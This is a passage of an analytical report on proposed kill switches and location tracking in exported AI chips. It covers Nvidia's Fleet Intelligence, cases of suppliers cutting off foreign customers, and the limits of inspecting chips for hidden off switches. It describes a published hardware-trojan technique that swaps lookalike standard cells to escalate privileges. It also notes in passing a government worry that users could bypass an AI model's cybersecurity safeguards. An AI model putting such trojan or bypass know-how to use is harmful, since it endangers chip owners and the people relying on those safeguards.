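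Reber says researchers found flaws in Clipper that might let malicious parties tamper with it. That is true in a sense, but the flaw Blaze found helped users escape the government's control and didn't let strangers listen to anyone's calls. No theft of the escrowed keys is publicly known either, although so few people used Clipper that thieves had little reason to try.

Clipper failed mainly because people didn't want it. Security experts and privacy advocates argued that it would weaken encryption and that criminals would exploit it, and the government gave up amid what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls a fierce backlash. Clipper was voluntary, and buyers could get encryption elsewhere to which the government held no key. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone that American investigators could tap. This history supports Reber's argument about trust much better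 than his argument about hackers.

### From reading messages to disabling chips

An agency with access to escrowed keys could eavesdrop unnoticed for years, whereas a data centre's owner would notice at once if it were disabled. Each use of a kill switch would also warn other buyers, which gives the government that controls it a reason to hold back in ordinary times. That reason might count for very little in a war or a severe crisis, the situations that a foreign defence ministry plans for.

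The damage differs too. A stolen Clipper key would expose one device's calls, including old ones that someone had recorded. A stolen shutdown key would expose no data, but it could stop many chips at once if they all accepted commands signed with it. Giving each chip its own key would reduce this danger, but someone would have to store all the keys, and attackers would then target that store.

As with Blaze's discovery, a smuggler or a state with good engineers might find a way to keep an AI chip running after its licence expired. That would make the control less useful but no more dangerous to honest owners. Reber doesn't raise this objection, perhaps because a kill switch that foreign states could defeat would frighten his foreign customers less. The objection should matter a lot to an American legislator, because the control might then restrain only the owners who obeyed the rules anyway.

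Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives than buyers of Clipper, who could easily do without it. Distrust would therefore probably reduce Nvidia's sales more slowly than it ended Clipper. A company that badly needed computing power might accept a kill switch it disliked, but China's effort to replace foreign chips suggests that a large state would do so only for as long as it had to.

The Action Fund says location checks differ from Clipper in three ways. They need no new hardware, they can't read a user's data, and companies would run them openly. These are good defences of location checks, but the same could be true of Petrie's operating licence, which might need only new firmware, would read no data and could work in the open. A control can therefore differ from Clipper in all three ways and still let a foreign government stop a data centre.

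### What the argument leaves of location checks

The week Reber's post appeared, Taipei Times (2025) quoted Michael Kratsios, a senior US official, as saying there was discussion of software or physical changes to chips to track their location better. Reber barely mentioned location tracking, although it was closer to becoming policy than a kill switch was.

Most of Reber's arguments are weaker against location tracking than against kill switches, because a chip keeps working even if an attacker breaks its location check. In his car analogy, the dealer would know roughly which country the car was parked in but could not control the brake.

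The argument from trust still mostly holds, since a foreign buyer may dislike reporting to Washington even when nothing can be switched off. According to Transformer, Nvidia sees backdoors and tracking as the same problem because both could make overseas customers distrust it and reduce its market share. That commercial worry is legitimate, but it is separate from the objection about hackers, and Nvidia's later conduct suggests that the company can tolerate it.

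Supporters of the Act have tried to claim Reber's support. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors", but leaves out the sentence's first word, "optional". A location check that the law requires before export would not be optional, so Reber's standard doesn't support it, even if it would be software and would disable nothing.

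### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, four months after the post, Nvidia introduced the tracking tool it now calls Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's headline described the software as "Opt-In", and at that stage it closely fitted Reber's idea of acceptable software. According to TecnoAndroid, the part that runs on customers' servers is open source, so customers can inspect the code. That part sends their telemetry to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.

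Nvidia presented the tool as a way to manage data centres. It confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether this would help against smuggling, Infobae reports. When MIT Technology Review questioned the company in early October 2026, Nvidia avoided a direct answer and said that the diversion found by authorities and the media was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

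Bill Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia suggests more confidence. He said on 12 November that the company's representatives had responded to the Chip Security Act's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Foster said he hadn't asked why the company didn't adopt tracking voluntarily if it was possible.

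Foster has an interest in telling this story because it helps his bill. An engineer who says "we can do this" may mean only that chips can respond to a server, not that the whole system would work reliably worldwide. If Foster is right, the account is awkward for the Semiconductor Industry Association, which had opposed the bill on behalf of Nvidia and others. It isn't especially awkward for Reber, who never claimed that tracking was impossible.

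The tool soon became less voluntary. In November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. According to Tom's Hardware, others could still decline, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

The requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November went further. It applies outside the United States to neoclouds, the cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

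Nvidia's announcement did not give a start date, say which generations of chips the rule covered or explain what would happen to companies that refused, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* likewise found no enforcement procedure or penalties.

On 3 December, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that the company had developed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had promoted the same tool as a convenience for data-centre managers. Huang also said that no company could stop smuggling alone (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

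### Whether Nvidia changed its position

Nothing in Nvidia's November software announcement gave the company a way to disable chips, and an owner who removed the software would still have a working chip. This reassures foreign owners, but it also makes the tool weak against smugglers, who have no reason to install it.

Nvidia did change on consent. Reber had defended software that customers use "with the user's knowledge and consent". A foreign neocloud will know about Fleet Intelligence, but it can no longer refuse it and expect its relationship with Nvidia to continue as before. Accepting it could reasonably be called consent, like a tenant's consent to the terms of a lease, if the neocloud has other suppliers. But a company whose clients have written all their software for Nvidia's chips has very little choice.

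The purpose changed as well. Reber's examples of good software were diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and security updates, all of which serve the customer. A location record for American auditors mainly serves the US government. The neocloud may benefit indirectly if audits make the government more willing to let it buy chips, but it is unlikely to have asked for the audits.

Fleet Intelligence therefore fits Reber's distinction between software and hardware but weakens his reason for it. He accepted software because users controlled it. If Nvidia can make software compulsory by controlling who gets its chips, calling a future control "only software" should reassure foreign customers less. Nvidia could answer that tracking needs a weaker form of consent because it does much less harm than disabling a chip. That position would be sensible, and better than Reber's, but Nvidia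 would have to give up the claim that user control is what makes a feature acceptable.

### A company's promise and its government's law

Reber ended by saying that there were no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in Nvidia's chips: "That's not how trustworthy systems are built — and never will be." Strictly, this is a statement about trustworthy systems in general, though it sounds like a promise about Nvidia's future chips. Nvidia would have been unwise to make that promise, because it can't decide what American law will require.

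Huang told the Senate hearing that the company's responsibility was to "comply fully" with whatever policy Washington adopted. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times put those words in a headline, *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). Huang was trying to reassure senators who doubted that Nvidia obeyed the export rules, but a Chinese buyer could read his statement as an admission that Nvidia would install a kill switch if Congress required one.

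An American company could hardly have given the committee any other answer. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether such companies could hold sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", and told Huang that "allegiance to this country is not negotiable" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Congress required kill switches in exported chips, Nvidia could lobby for repeal, challenge the law in court or stop exporting those chips, but it could not lawfully keep selling them abroad without the switches.

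Nvidia's opposition still gives foreign buyers some protection. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that Huang had lobbied hard to keep chip restrictions out of the previous year's defence bill and had won another year without them. Her complaint suggests that the company can delay laws it dislikes. By the end of 2026, however, it had become less willing to try. The Standard described its new openness to export limits as a notable shift after long resistance.

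The government can also influence Nvidia without passing a law. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after the White House intervened. According to KIOS, he told House members that Vice President JD Vance had phoned the board to urge his return. Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles* reports that the company is also creating a national security team of people with government experience to deal with the American intelligence community. None of this is evidence of a backdoor, but a foreign security service would be careless to ignore how close Nvidia's leadership now is to the US government.

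Nvidia's commercial interests make its denial harder to interpret. In 2025 Huang put China's AI market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to U.S. industry", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). A company that wanted to reopen that market would deny having kill switches whether or not the denial was true. But the same interest gave Nvidia a strong reason not to build one. If researchers had found a hidden switch in the H20, Nvidia could have lost customers in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia as well as in China.

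Nvidia's record on smuggling is a reason for some caution about its assurances. Huang had previously said there was no evidence of diversion, but on 3 December he told senators that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. Warren accused him of lying about it, which he denied. Nvidia's statements about its chips' design are more reliable than those about smuggling, though, because it is in a much better position to know what its own engineers put into a chip than what a customer's customer did with a server in Malaysia.

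Reber's denial was probably true when he made it. Nvidia knew its product, had a lot to lose by lying, and faced no public law requiring a kill switch. But the denial covered only the chips and firmware that existed in August 2025. Nvidia can sign new firmware for chips it has already sold, so even a buyer who believed Reber would have to consider, before installing each update, whether the company was still free to leave out a kill switch.

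## Has equipment been disabled across borders before, and which other states worry?

Suppliers have cut off foreign customers several times since 2022, but no chipmaker is publicly known to have disabled an AI chip from abroad. The best-documented cases involve cloud services and software, because the companies confirmed what they had done. The evidence about hardware is weaker, and one manufacturer denies sending any command.

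### Nayara Energy loses Microsoft and SAP

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-biggest refinery. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Microsoft halted Nayara's cloud services four days later, according to Mint's *A year after Nayara blip, Microsoft promises Indian clients full sovereign cloud*. Staff lost access to their official email and company data. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) reported that they used the Indian company Rediff to stay in touch.

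Microsoft is American, and India had not recognised the European sanctions. Microsoft later told India's IT ministry that an automated compliance system had caused the outage. Its written explanation, quoted in The Indian Express' *Govt keen firms in critical sectors use ‘Made in India’ cloud systems*, said the system enforced sanctions worldwide by default and treated Nayara's account as subject to EU law. If that is right, no EU official told Microsoft to cut off the refinery's email, and no senior manager at Microsoft had to approve it. Microsoft has since added a review by senior leadership before it suspends a customer.

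Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court. The court issued notice, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The outage had lasted about eight days.

The harm from the outage is hard to judge, but it was probably smaller than the harm from losing ships. Nayara told the court that its employees could not reach data they needed for their daily work. Once the service was back, it announced "no disruption to business continuity", as quoted in Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). The refinery reduced its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions.

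Nayara's dispute with SAP, the German maker of business software, lasted much longer. SAP's Indian subsidiary suspended support in July 2025, including maintenance and the developer keys that customers need to modify SAP's code. Mint reported that Nayara could not make the updates required by a change to India's goods and services tax. SAP argued that the subsidiary had to follow EU sanctions because it belonged to a German group. Nayara replied that Indian law governed the contracts.

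The High Court declined to give Nayara immediate relief. In September 2026, about 14 months after the suspension, it ordered SAP to restore the services and said SAP appeared to have broken its contract, according to Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026).

A chipmaker could put similar pressure on a foreign customer without a kill switch, by refusing to supply firmware updates. The data centre would keep running but gradually fall behind on security fixes. Its owner would have time to go to court, although a court can usually pressure a foreign supplier only through the supplier's business in the country. Microsoft and SAP had a lot of business to protect in India, but a supplier that had already lost a country's market would have less reason to comply.

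### The American order against two AI models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model. Anthropic announced the order, and a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

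The government was worried that users could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use in cybersecurity work, such as finding vulnerabilities in software. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and called the order disproportionate. The order was directed at foreigners, but Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, including Americans, instead of trying to separate users by nationality. Its other models remained available.

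The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring general access the next day, 19 days after the order. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick acted after the company agreed to look for and address security risks. A few days earlier, the government had let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, reportedly about 100, that operate or defend critical infrastructure, while similar foreign organisations had to wait.

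For a foreign government, this is the most worrying of the confirmed cases, because Washington gave the order openly and a company that disagreed with it still obeyed. But the order stopped a service that customers reached through Anthropic and didn't disable anyone's chips. A foreign company with its own data centre could have kept running other models there.

### Locked harvesters and stalled inverters

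In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from Agrotek, a John Deere dealership in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN's account, carried by CTV News, relies on an unnamed local contact. The contact said the troops had moved some of the machines more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where they could not start the harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. GPS in the machines had revealed the route.

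CNN's contact didn't say who had locked the stolen machines. The trade magazine Farm Equipment (2022) credits the dealership. Väderstad, a Swedish company that made some of the stolen equipment, also said the machines had been locked remotely, according to DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022). The claim that they were locked remotely is therefore fairly well supported, but none of these accounts describes an order from John Deere's headquarters or any government.

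The lock may not have lasted. The harvesters were reportedly idle on a farm near Grozny, but CNN's contact believed the thieves had found consultants in Russia to help them bypass it. DW mentions experts who thought someone could hack the software, and notes that some American farmers already used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to avoid restrictions on repairs. A state trying to unlock smuggled AI chips could hire better engineers than a group of looters, though the chips' lock might also be harder to break.

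If Agrotek locked the machines, it was protecting its own stolen property, which is closer to the phone features that Nvidia's David Reber accepted than to a kill switch held by an outsider. Supporters of export controls might like to lock smuggled chips in the same way, but the government locking them would never have owned them, and the company running them might have paid for them in full.

The hardware case most like the dispute over AI chips began in November 2024, when solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that homes and electricity grids use. Deye also supplied hardware and software for inverters sold by the American company Sol-Ark. The affected units carried Deye's own brand, and Sol-Ark said others had sold them in the United States and Puerto Rico without authorisation.

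Deye told the German technology site heise online (*Photovoltaics*) that it had not remotely controlled the inverters. It said each inverter regularly checks whether it is authorised and automatically displays a warning if the check fails. Deye described this as a safety measure, because the units lacked the certification required in the American market. But EG4 Electronics (2024), in a joint statement with the inverter maker Luxpowertek, noted that the on-screen messages referred to exclusivity agreements. Both companies compete with Deye and had a reason to publicise its trouble. Still, the reference to exclusivity suggests that the check protected sales territories as well as safety.

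Deye's explanation is only partly reassuring, because the owners had bought inverters that could shut themselves off if they were not authorised to run. This resembles an operating licence with terms set by the manufacturer. Nobody at Deye would have needed to send a command on the day the inverters stopped.

Deye said that only a few inverters had displayed the message, all in the United States, but BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* (2024), a German blog post, also collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. The post interprets Sol-Ark's statement to mean that inverters without an internet connection kept working. If so, the check may have depended on information from outside the device.

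Sol-Ark offered the affected owners replacement inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year. An anonymous reader of the blog reported from Costa Rica that Deye had taken 16 days to supply an unlocking code for a European model, and that there had been no power or water in the meantime. This single comment is weak evidence of how long recovery usually took.

| Case | Who cut off the user | Means | On whose authority | Recovery |
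|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara, July 2025 | Microsoft | Suspended cloud services | Microsoft's automated reading of EU sanctions | About 8 days |
| Nayara, July 2025 | SAP India | Suspended software support | SAP's reading of EU sanctions | Court order after about 14 months |
| Two Claude models, June 2026 | Anthropic | Disabled access for everyone | US Commerce Department | General access began to return after 19 days; some American organisations regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier |
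| Farm machines, spring 2022 | Probably the dealer | Remote lock | No government order known | Unknown |
| Solar inverters, November 2024 | Disputed | Automatic authorisation check, according to Deye | Deye's sales and certification rules | Unclear; one owner reported 16 days |

In three of these cases, the cut-off affected people it did not need to affect. Microsoft later said its assumption about EU jurisdiction was no longer appropriate for India, Anthropic disconnected Americans, and the owner in Costa Rica apparently lost power because of a dispute over the American market. Companies that fear a penalty, or cannot easily tell their customers apart, tend to cut off too many. A chipmaker under orders to disable smuggled chips would have the same incentive, and might disable chips whose location or owner it could not confirm.

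### Undocumented radios in Chinese equipment

The United States also worries about foreign hardware. In May 2025, a Reuters report carried by TechCentral said that American experts who take apart grid-connected equipment had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. The report said they had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

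Electricity companies normally put inverters behind a firewall to stop them communicating directly with China. A hidden radio would bypass the firewall. Someone could then destabilise the grid by switching off many inverters at once or changing their settings. A hidden radio could also defeat an air gap around an AI data centre, if its signal could get out of the building.

The evidence is limited. Reuters relied on two anonymous people, who did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found, and it could not establish how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. Nobody reported that anyone had used the radios to disable equipment. The US Department of Energy said undocumented functions might have no malicious purpose, but buyers needed to know about them. A Chinese embassy spokesman in Washington accused critics of stretching the idea of national security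 and smearing China's achievements.

Europe has more to lose than the United States if the suspicion is correct. The European Solar Manufacturing Council estimates that Chinese-made inverters connect more than 200 gigawatts of European solar capacity. Experts told Reuters that control over 3 or 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption. American officials, like the Chinese regulator with the H20, had to consider what a foreign government might order its companies to do. But the Americans had a report of physical components that should not have been there, whereas the regulator's notice on the H20 mentioned no such discovery.

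The American response also resembled China's in mixing security with industrial policy. The US Federal Communications Commission has added foreign-produced inverters to its Covered List of equipment that it considers a national security risk. SunSpec, a solar industry alliance, says in *How SunSpec Certifications Can Support FCC Compliance* that an inverter generally counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and at least 65 per cent of its components, by cost, come from there. An inverter from a friendly country such as Germany therefore counts as foreign, just as a Chinese one does. The listing certainly helps American manufacturers, and it may also protect the grid.

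### Europe's concern about cloud services and models

European officials worried about an American kill switch before June 2026, but mostly one affecting cloud services. Semafor's *EU, India push for tech sovereignty* reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the European cloud market, and that Europeans feared President Trump might exploit this in a political dispute. The EU produced a plan to support local companies and reduce its reliance on foreign technology.

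*Get over your X*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, had argued for something similar. It recommended building "just enough" European capability in space, chips, cloud computing and AI to escape the most dangerous dependencies, without trying to replace every American product. It illustrated the danger with an invented scenario in which Trump gives himself power in November 2026 to shut foreigners out of American digital services. The Commerce Department also tightens chip licensing and European orders are put on hold, but nobody disables chips that Europe already has.

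The real order against Anthropic's models came in June. Politico called it a "wake-up call" about a kill switch that had long seemed hypothetical, according to Semafor's *US’ Mythos restrictions heighten EU tech fears*. In response, European leaders called for the continent to develop its own frontier AI models. Support extended well beyond the governing parties, and a prominent leader of the French far right said that countries without such models would always depend on other powers' choices. In *Data dive*, Adshead (2026) described a wave of EU and UK measures to build up domestic technology.

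In October, more than three months after access returned, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the brief shutoff was still increasing Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

European companies were less alarmed than their governments. In Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says most still put AI adoption and performance ahead of full sovereignty. In May 2026, the French company Thales agreed to work with Google Cloud on a "sovereign cloud" in Germany, and the Spanish company Telefónica signed a very similar agreement for Spain. Chinese companies likewise kept seeking Nvidia chips while their government discouraged purchases.

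A European cloud company can protect its customers from an American provider that closes accounts, but it will probably still need American AI chips. If those chips had a kill switch, its customers could still be cut off. Most of the European measures therefore address account closures, which have already happened, but not the remote disabling of chips that China's regulator feared.

### India after the Nayara case

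India had a more direct reason to act because a company providing essential fuel had lost part of its computer systems. A senior Indian official told The Indian Express that the episode was a "wake up call" and that the government disliked depending so heavily on a foreign company. Officials were discussing a rule that would require companies in critical sectors, such as energy, telecommunications and banking, to use cloud systems made in India.

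The same official, who spoke anonymously, conceded that India did not yet have domestic cloud systems to rival the American ones. India also faces years of underinvestment in computing, a weak venture capital market and a late start on its own AI models, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Semafor. A strict rule to protect India's most important companies from a rare event could therefore leave them with worse technology.

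Microsoft has offered a compromise. Puneet Chandok, its president for South Asia, told Mint that Indian customers could have "full sovereign control", including over where their data is kept and who holds the encryption keys. According to Mint, he also said that foreign regulatory directives would not interrupt the service. That promise is hard to test before a crisis. Customers who hold their own keys may prevent Microsoft from reading their data, but the keys do not by themselves force Microsoft to keep the service running. An American company would also find it hard to ignore a direct order from the US government.

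The Hindustan Times opinion article *Starlink and the digital sovereignty question* (2026) proposes that dependence threatens sovereignty when an outsider can interrupt an essential service and India can't restore it before serious harm follows. By this test, using foreign technology is not a problem in itself, and a government can reduce the danger by arranging a substitute in advance. Nayara's loss of email was a near miss, because its staff could use Rediff and Microsoft restored the service within days. A hospital or a power grid might have had much less time before serious harm followed.

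### No known case involving AI chips

Sharma wrote in a newspaper column that, as of November 2026, there was no widely documented case of Nvidia, AMD or Intel publicly acknowledging that it had remotely disabled deployed chips because of an export violation. The claim is not based on a systematic search and covers only cases that a company admitted, but it agrees with everything publicly known about the H20 dispute.

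The lack of a known case is some evidence that none has happened, because a shutdown would be hard to hide from the chips' owner. If an American company had disabled a Chinese data centre, Beijing would have had a strong reason to publish the details in July 2025, when its regulator needed evidence, but it described no such incident. Sabotage of a single chip would be harder to recognise, because chips also fail for ordinary reasons.

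Still, a government might keep a shutdown function unused for years so that it would work in a war. The absence of past shutdowns is therefore much better evidence of how suppliers behave in ordinary times than of what their chips can do, which would matter more to a defence ministry.

The precedents are also weaker than they may look to such a ministry. No government in these cases ordered a supplier to disable hardware that a foreign customer lawfully owned. The governments involved acted on services or imposed sanctions, while the hardware cases arose from a theft and a commercial dispute. Ordering a chipmaker to shut down a foreign data centre would be a more serious step.

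The cases do show that companies will follow their home government's orders against the wishes of foreign customers, and sometimes go further than the orders require. If AI chips had a remotely controlled off switch, a foreign state could not safely assume that the chipmaker would refuse to use it. The state would also have trouble replacing the disabled chips. Nayara needed only another email provider, but a country whose data centres all used the same company's chips would have to buy and install thousands of new ones and adapt its software to them, while every other affected owner was trying to do the same.

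## Can a supplier prove that a chip has no hidden off switch?

The Chinese regulator asked Nvidia for material about backdoors in the H20 but didn't say what would satisfy it. Nothing Nvidia could have sent would have fully proved that the chip had no backdoor. A supplier can make an off switch harder to hide, and buyers can take their own measures to make it harder to use. But each measure covers only part of a chip's life, which runs from the first design files to the latest firmware update.

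### Presence and absence

To show that a chip has no hidden off switch, a tester would have to rule out every command, date, temperature and piece of data that might trigger one. Showing that a chip does have one only requires switching it off from outside, in a demonstration that other people can repeat.

Suppose a chip stops when it reads one particular 128-bit number. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 10²² years to try them all, while the person who chose the number needs only one attempt. Ordinary testing is therefore almost useless against a well-chosen trigger, and inspectors have to look for the circuit or code that recognises it. Engineers call a malicious circuit hidden in a chip a hardware trojan.

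Finding a circuit that can stop the chip doesn't prove that the chip has a hidden off switch either. A circuit like this can have a legitimate purpose, such as shutting the chip down when it overheats, so the inspector would have to work out whether anything else could trigger the circuit.

### The design and the factory

An AI chip starts as code that describes what each circuit should do. Software converts the code into a layout of billions of transistors, which Nvidia sends to its manufacturer, TSMC. With the code and the layout, an inspector could try to trace everything that could halt the chip. Some circuits may come from other companies, though, and the conversion software could insert something that isn't in the code. Nvidia would also have to show its most valuable secrets to a country whose companies want to replace it.

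The inspector would then need to know that the factory had followed the layout. Researchers who study this step usually grind or etch a chip and photograph it with an electron microscope. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) examined a public set of such images from four chips made with older manufacturing processes (90 to 28 nanometres). Designers build most of a chip's logic from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. In all four chips' libraries, the researchers found pairs of cells that did different jobs but looked the same, or almost the same, from the back of the chip. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0.

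Someone with access to the layout files could swap one of these cells for its opposite and reverse a decision inside the chip. Dorschel and colleagues designed such a swap for Ibex, a small open-source processor, and it let a program gain privileges it should not have had. An inspector using images like those in the public set would not have seen the change.

Lookalike cells were most common in the 28-nanometre library. AI chips use much finer processes, so the problem may be worse for them, but the study didn't test any. An improved way of comparing cells caught every swap that earlier researchers had planted in the four chips, and designers can avoid lookalikes without making a chip much larger or slower. More sensitive microscopy might tell some lookalikes apart, but using it across a whole chip would be expensive.

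Dorschel and colleagues assume that the designer is honest and that any tampering happens later. That is sensible for Nvidia, which has to trust TSMC. But the Chinese regulator distrusted Nvidia. If Nvidia had put an off switch in the design, the finished chip would match the official layout and pass the inspection.

A commenter on Schneier's blog suggested that anyone who believed the allegation would already be grinding down H20s and comparing them with known good chips, but it is unclear where a known good H20 would come from. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) notes that physical inspection usually needs a trusted reference image or layout, without which interpretation becomes subjective and error-prone. It favours electrical screening from outside the chip, which needs no design files and can leave the chip intact. However,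 this screening is worse at locating a suspicious circuit and may need larger samples to limit false alarms. Screening for chips that behave differently from the rest will also miss a feature they all share.

### What a sample of 300 chips can show

Inspection under a microscope destroys the chip, so a buyer can check only a sample. The chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

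If a share p of the chips has been altered and an inspector has a chance d of recognising an altered chip, the chance of finding at least one by inspecting n chips is 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. For example, if 1 per cent of the chips are altered and the inspector never misses one, testing 300 chips gives a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding one. This assumes that the buyer picks the chips at random from a much larger stock.

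| Share of chips altered | Chance of recognising an altered chip | Chance of finding at least one in 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If each chip cost $10,000, 300 chips would cost $3 million, which a government could easily afford. The microscope time and the specialists would probably be harder to find.

The last row of the table matters most for an off switch. A supplier who wanted to shut down a data centre would have strong reason to put the switch in every chip, because disabling 1 per cent of them would achieve very little. Inspecting 300 chips would then be no better than inspecting one, because an inspector who doesn't recognise the circuit in the first chip won't recognise the same circuit in the others.

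Sampling is much better at catching someone who tampers with some of the chips after they leave the factory. A Chinese buyer could have used it on the H200s that went through American testing, for example. The buyer should take a sample from each shipment, since a tamperer would probably target particular shipments.

The result also applies only to the chips as they were on the day of the inspection. If the maker signs a firmware update a month later and the operator installs it, every chip in the data centre may behave differently, even those identical to the ones that passed.

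### Britain's inspection of Huawei

To check firmware, reviewers have to read the source code that programmers wrote and then confirm that the binary (the machine-readable version that the device runs) came from that code. They usually do this by building the binary again from the source and comparing it with the original. If the two binaries match, the reviewers have established binary equivalence.

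Britain spent years seeking this kind of proof about products from a foreign supplier it considered risky. In November 2010 Huawei, which also makes telecoms equipment, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) directed its work, and the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. From 2014 an oversight board reported to the government every year. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Ernst & Young checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

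The inspectors had access to source code and equipment, which is much more than a chip buyer normally gets. In 2019 they completed 42 evaluations of single products and four of whole network deployments, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). The centre had 39 staff at the end of that year.

Even so, the inspectors struggled to show that the code they had read was the code in use. The NCSC wanted the centre to check this routinely for every product version in Britain, according to an earlier board report quoted by Commsrisk, a telecoms risk news site. By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight product builds, each as a special project. Huawei also supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators and changed them with very large patches, so the inspectors had to analyse different code for each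 operator.

The board became less confident as the centre learned more. Its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Later reports, including the one for 2019, offered "only limited assurance". The NCSC blamed the defects that the centre found on poor engineering, including old software components and basic coding errors, and did not think the Chinese state was responsible. When Huawei fixed one set of critical vulnerabilities in 2019, it introduced another major problem.

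This finding is a problem for any supplier trying to prove that its product has no hidden off switch. The NCSC warned that an attacker who knew of the flaws and had enough access might be able to stop part of a network from working. A foreign intelligence service that found such a flaw first could use it as an off switch, even if nobody had designed it as one. A supplier could also plant a flaw on purpose and call it a mistake, and reviewers reading the code might be unable to tell.

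Some critics thought the exercise was hopeless. A report from the defence think tank RUSI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Boss*, argued that it is far easier to hide a backdoor than to find one. An article in Lawfare went further and called technical mitigation of the risk from Huawei equipment impossible. The NCSC replied in effect that finding so many flaws showed the system was working. The NCSC's case is stronger than the critics allowed, because operators learned from the centre's work what to repair, and the NCSC was able to order Huawei to rewrite the worst code. But RUSI was right about the difficulty of finding backdoors, and inspectors cannot certify that a product contains nothing hidden.

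The inspections reached no verdict on backdoors. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions so that Huawei could no longer get processors it had designed with American technology. Huawei would have to redesign its equipment around other companies' chips or build new chips with untested tools. The NCSC concluded that gaining confidence in the new equipment would be "extremely challenging" and perhaps impossible. In July the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from 5G networks by 2027. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Consults on Plans to Restrict Huawei's Involvement in Telecoms Networks* describes the later proposal to make removal a legal duty.

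The sanctions also threatened the inspections directly, because they could stop Huawei from sending designs and binaries to its own centre in Banbury. To keep the centre running, Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company, which took over on 1 November 2020. The centre produced 30 reports that year. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* recorded that Huawei had fixed every vulnerability the centre reported, but found no overall improvement in the quality of its engineering.

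A Chinese centre for inspecting Nvidia's chips would be even more exposed to American policy. Britain was inspecting a Chinese company's products when the United States, a third country, intervened. With Nvidia, the government that China distrusts also has power over the supplier, and could forbid it to hand over its designs.

### Nuclear detectors that neither side trusted

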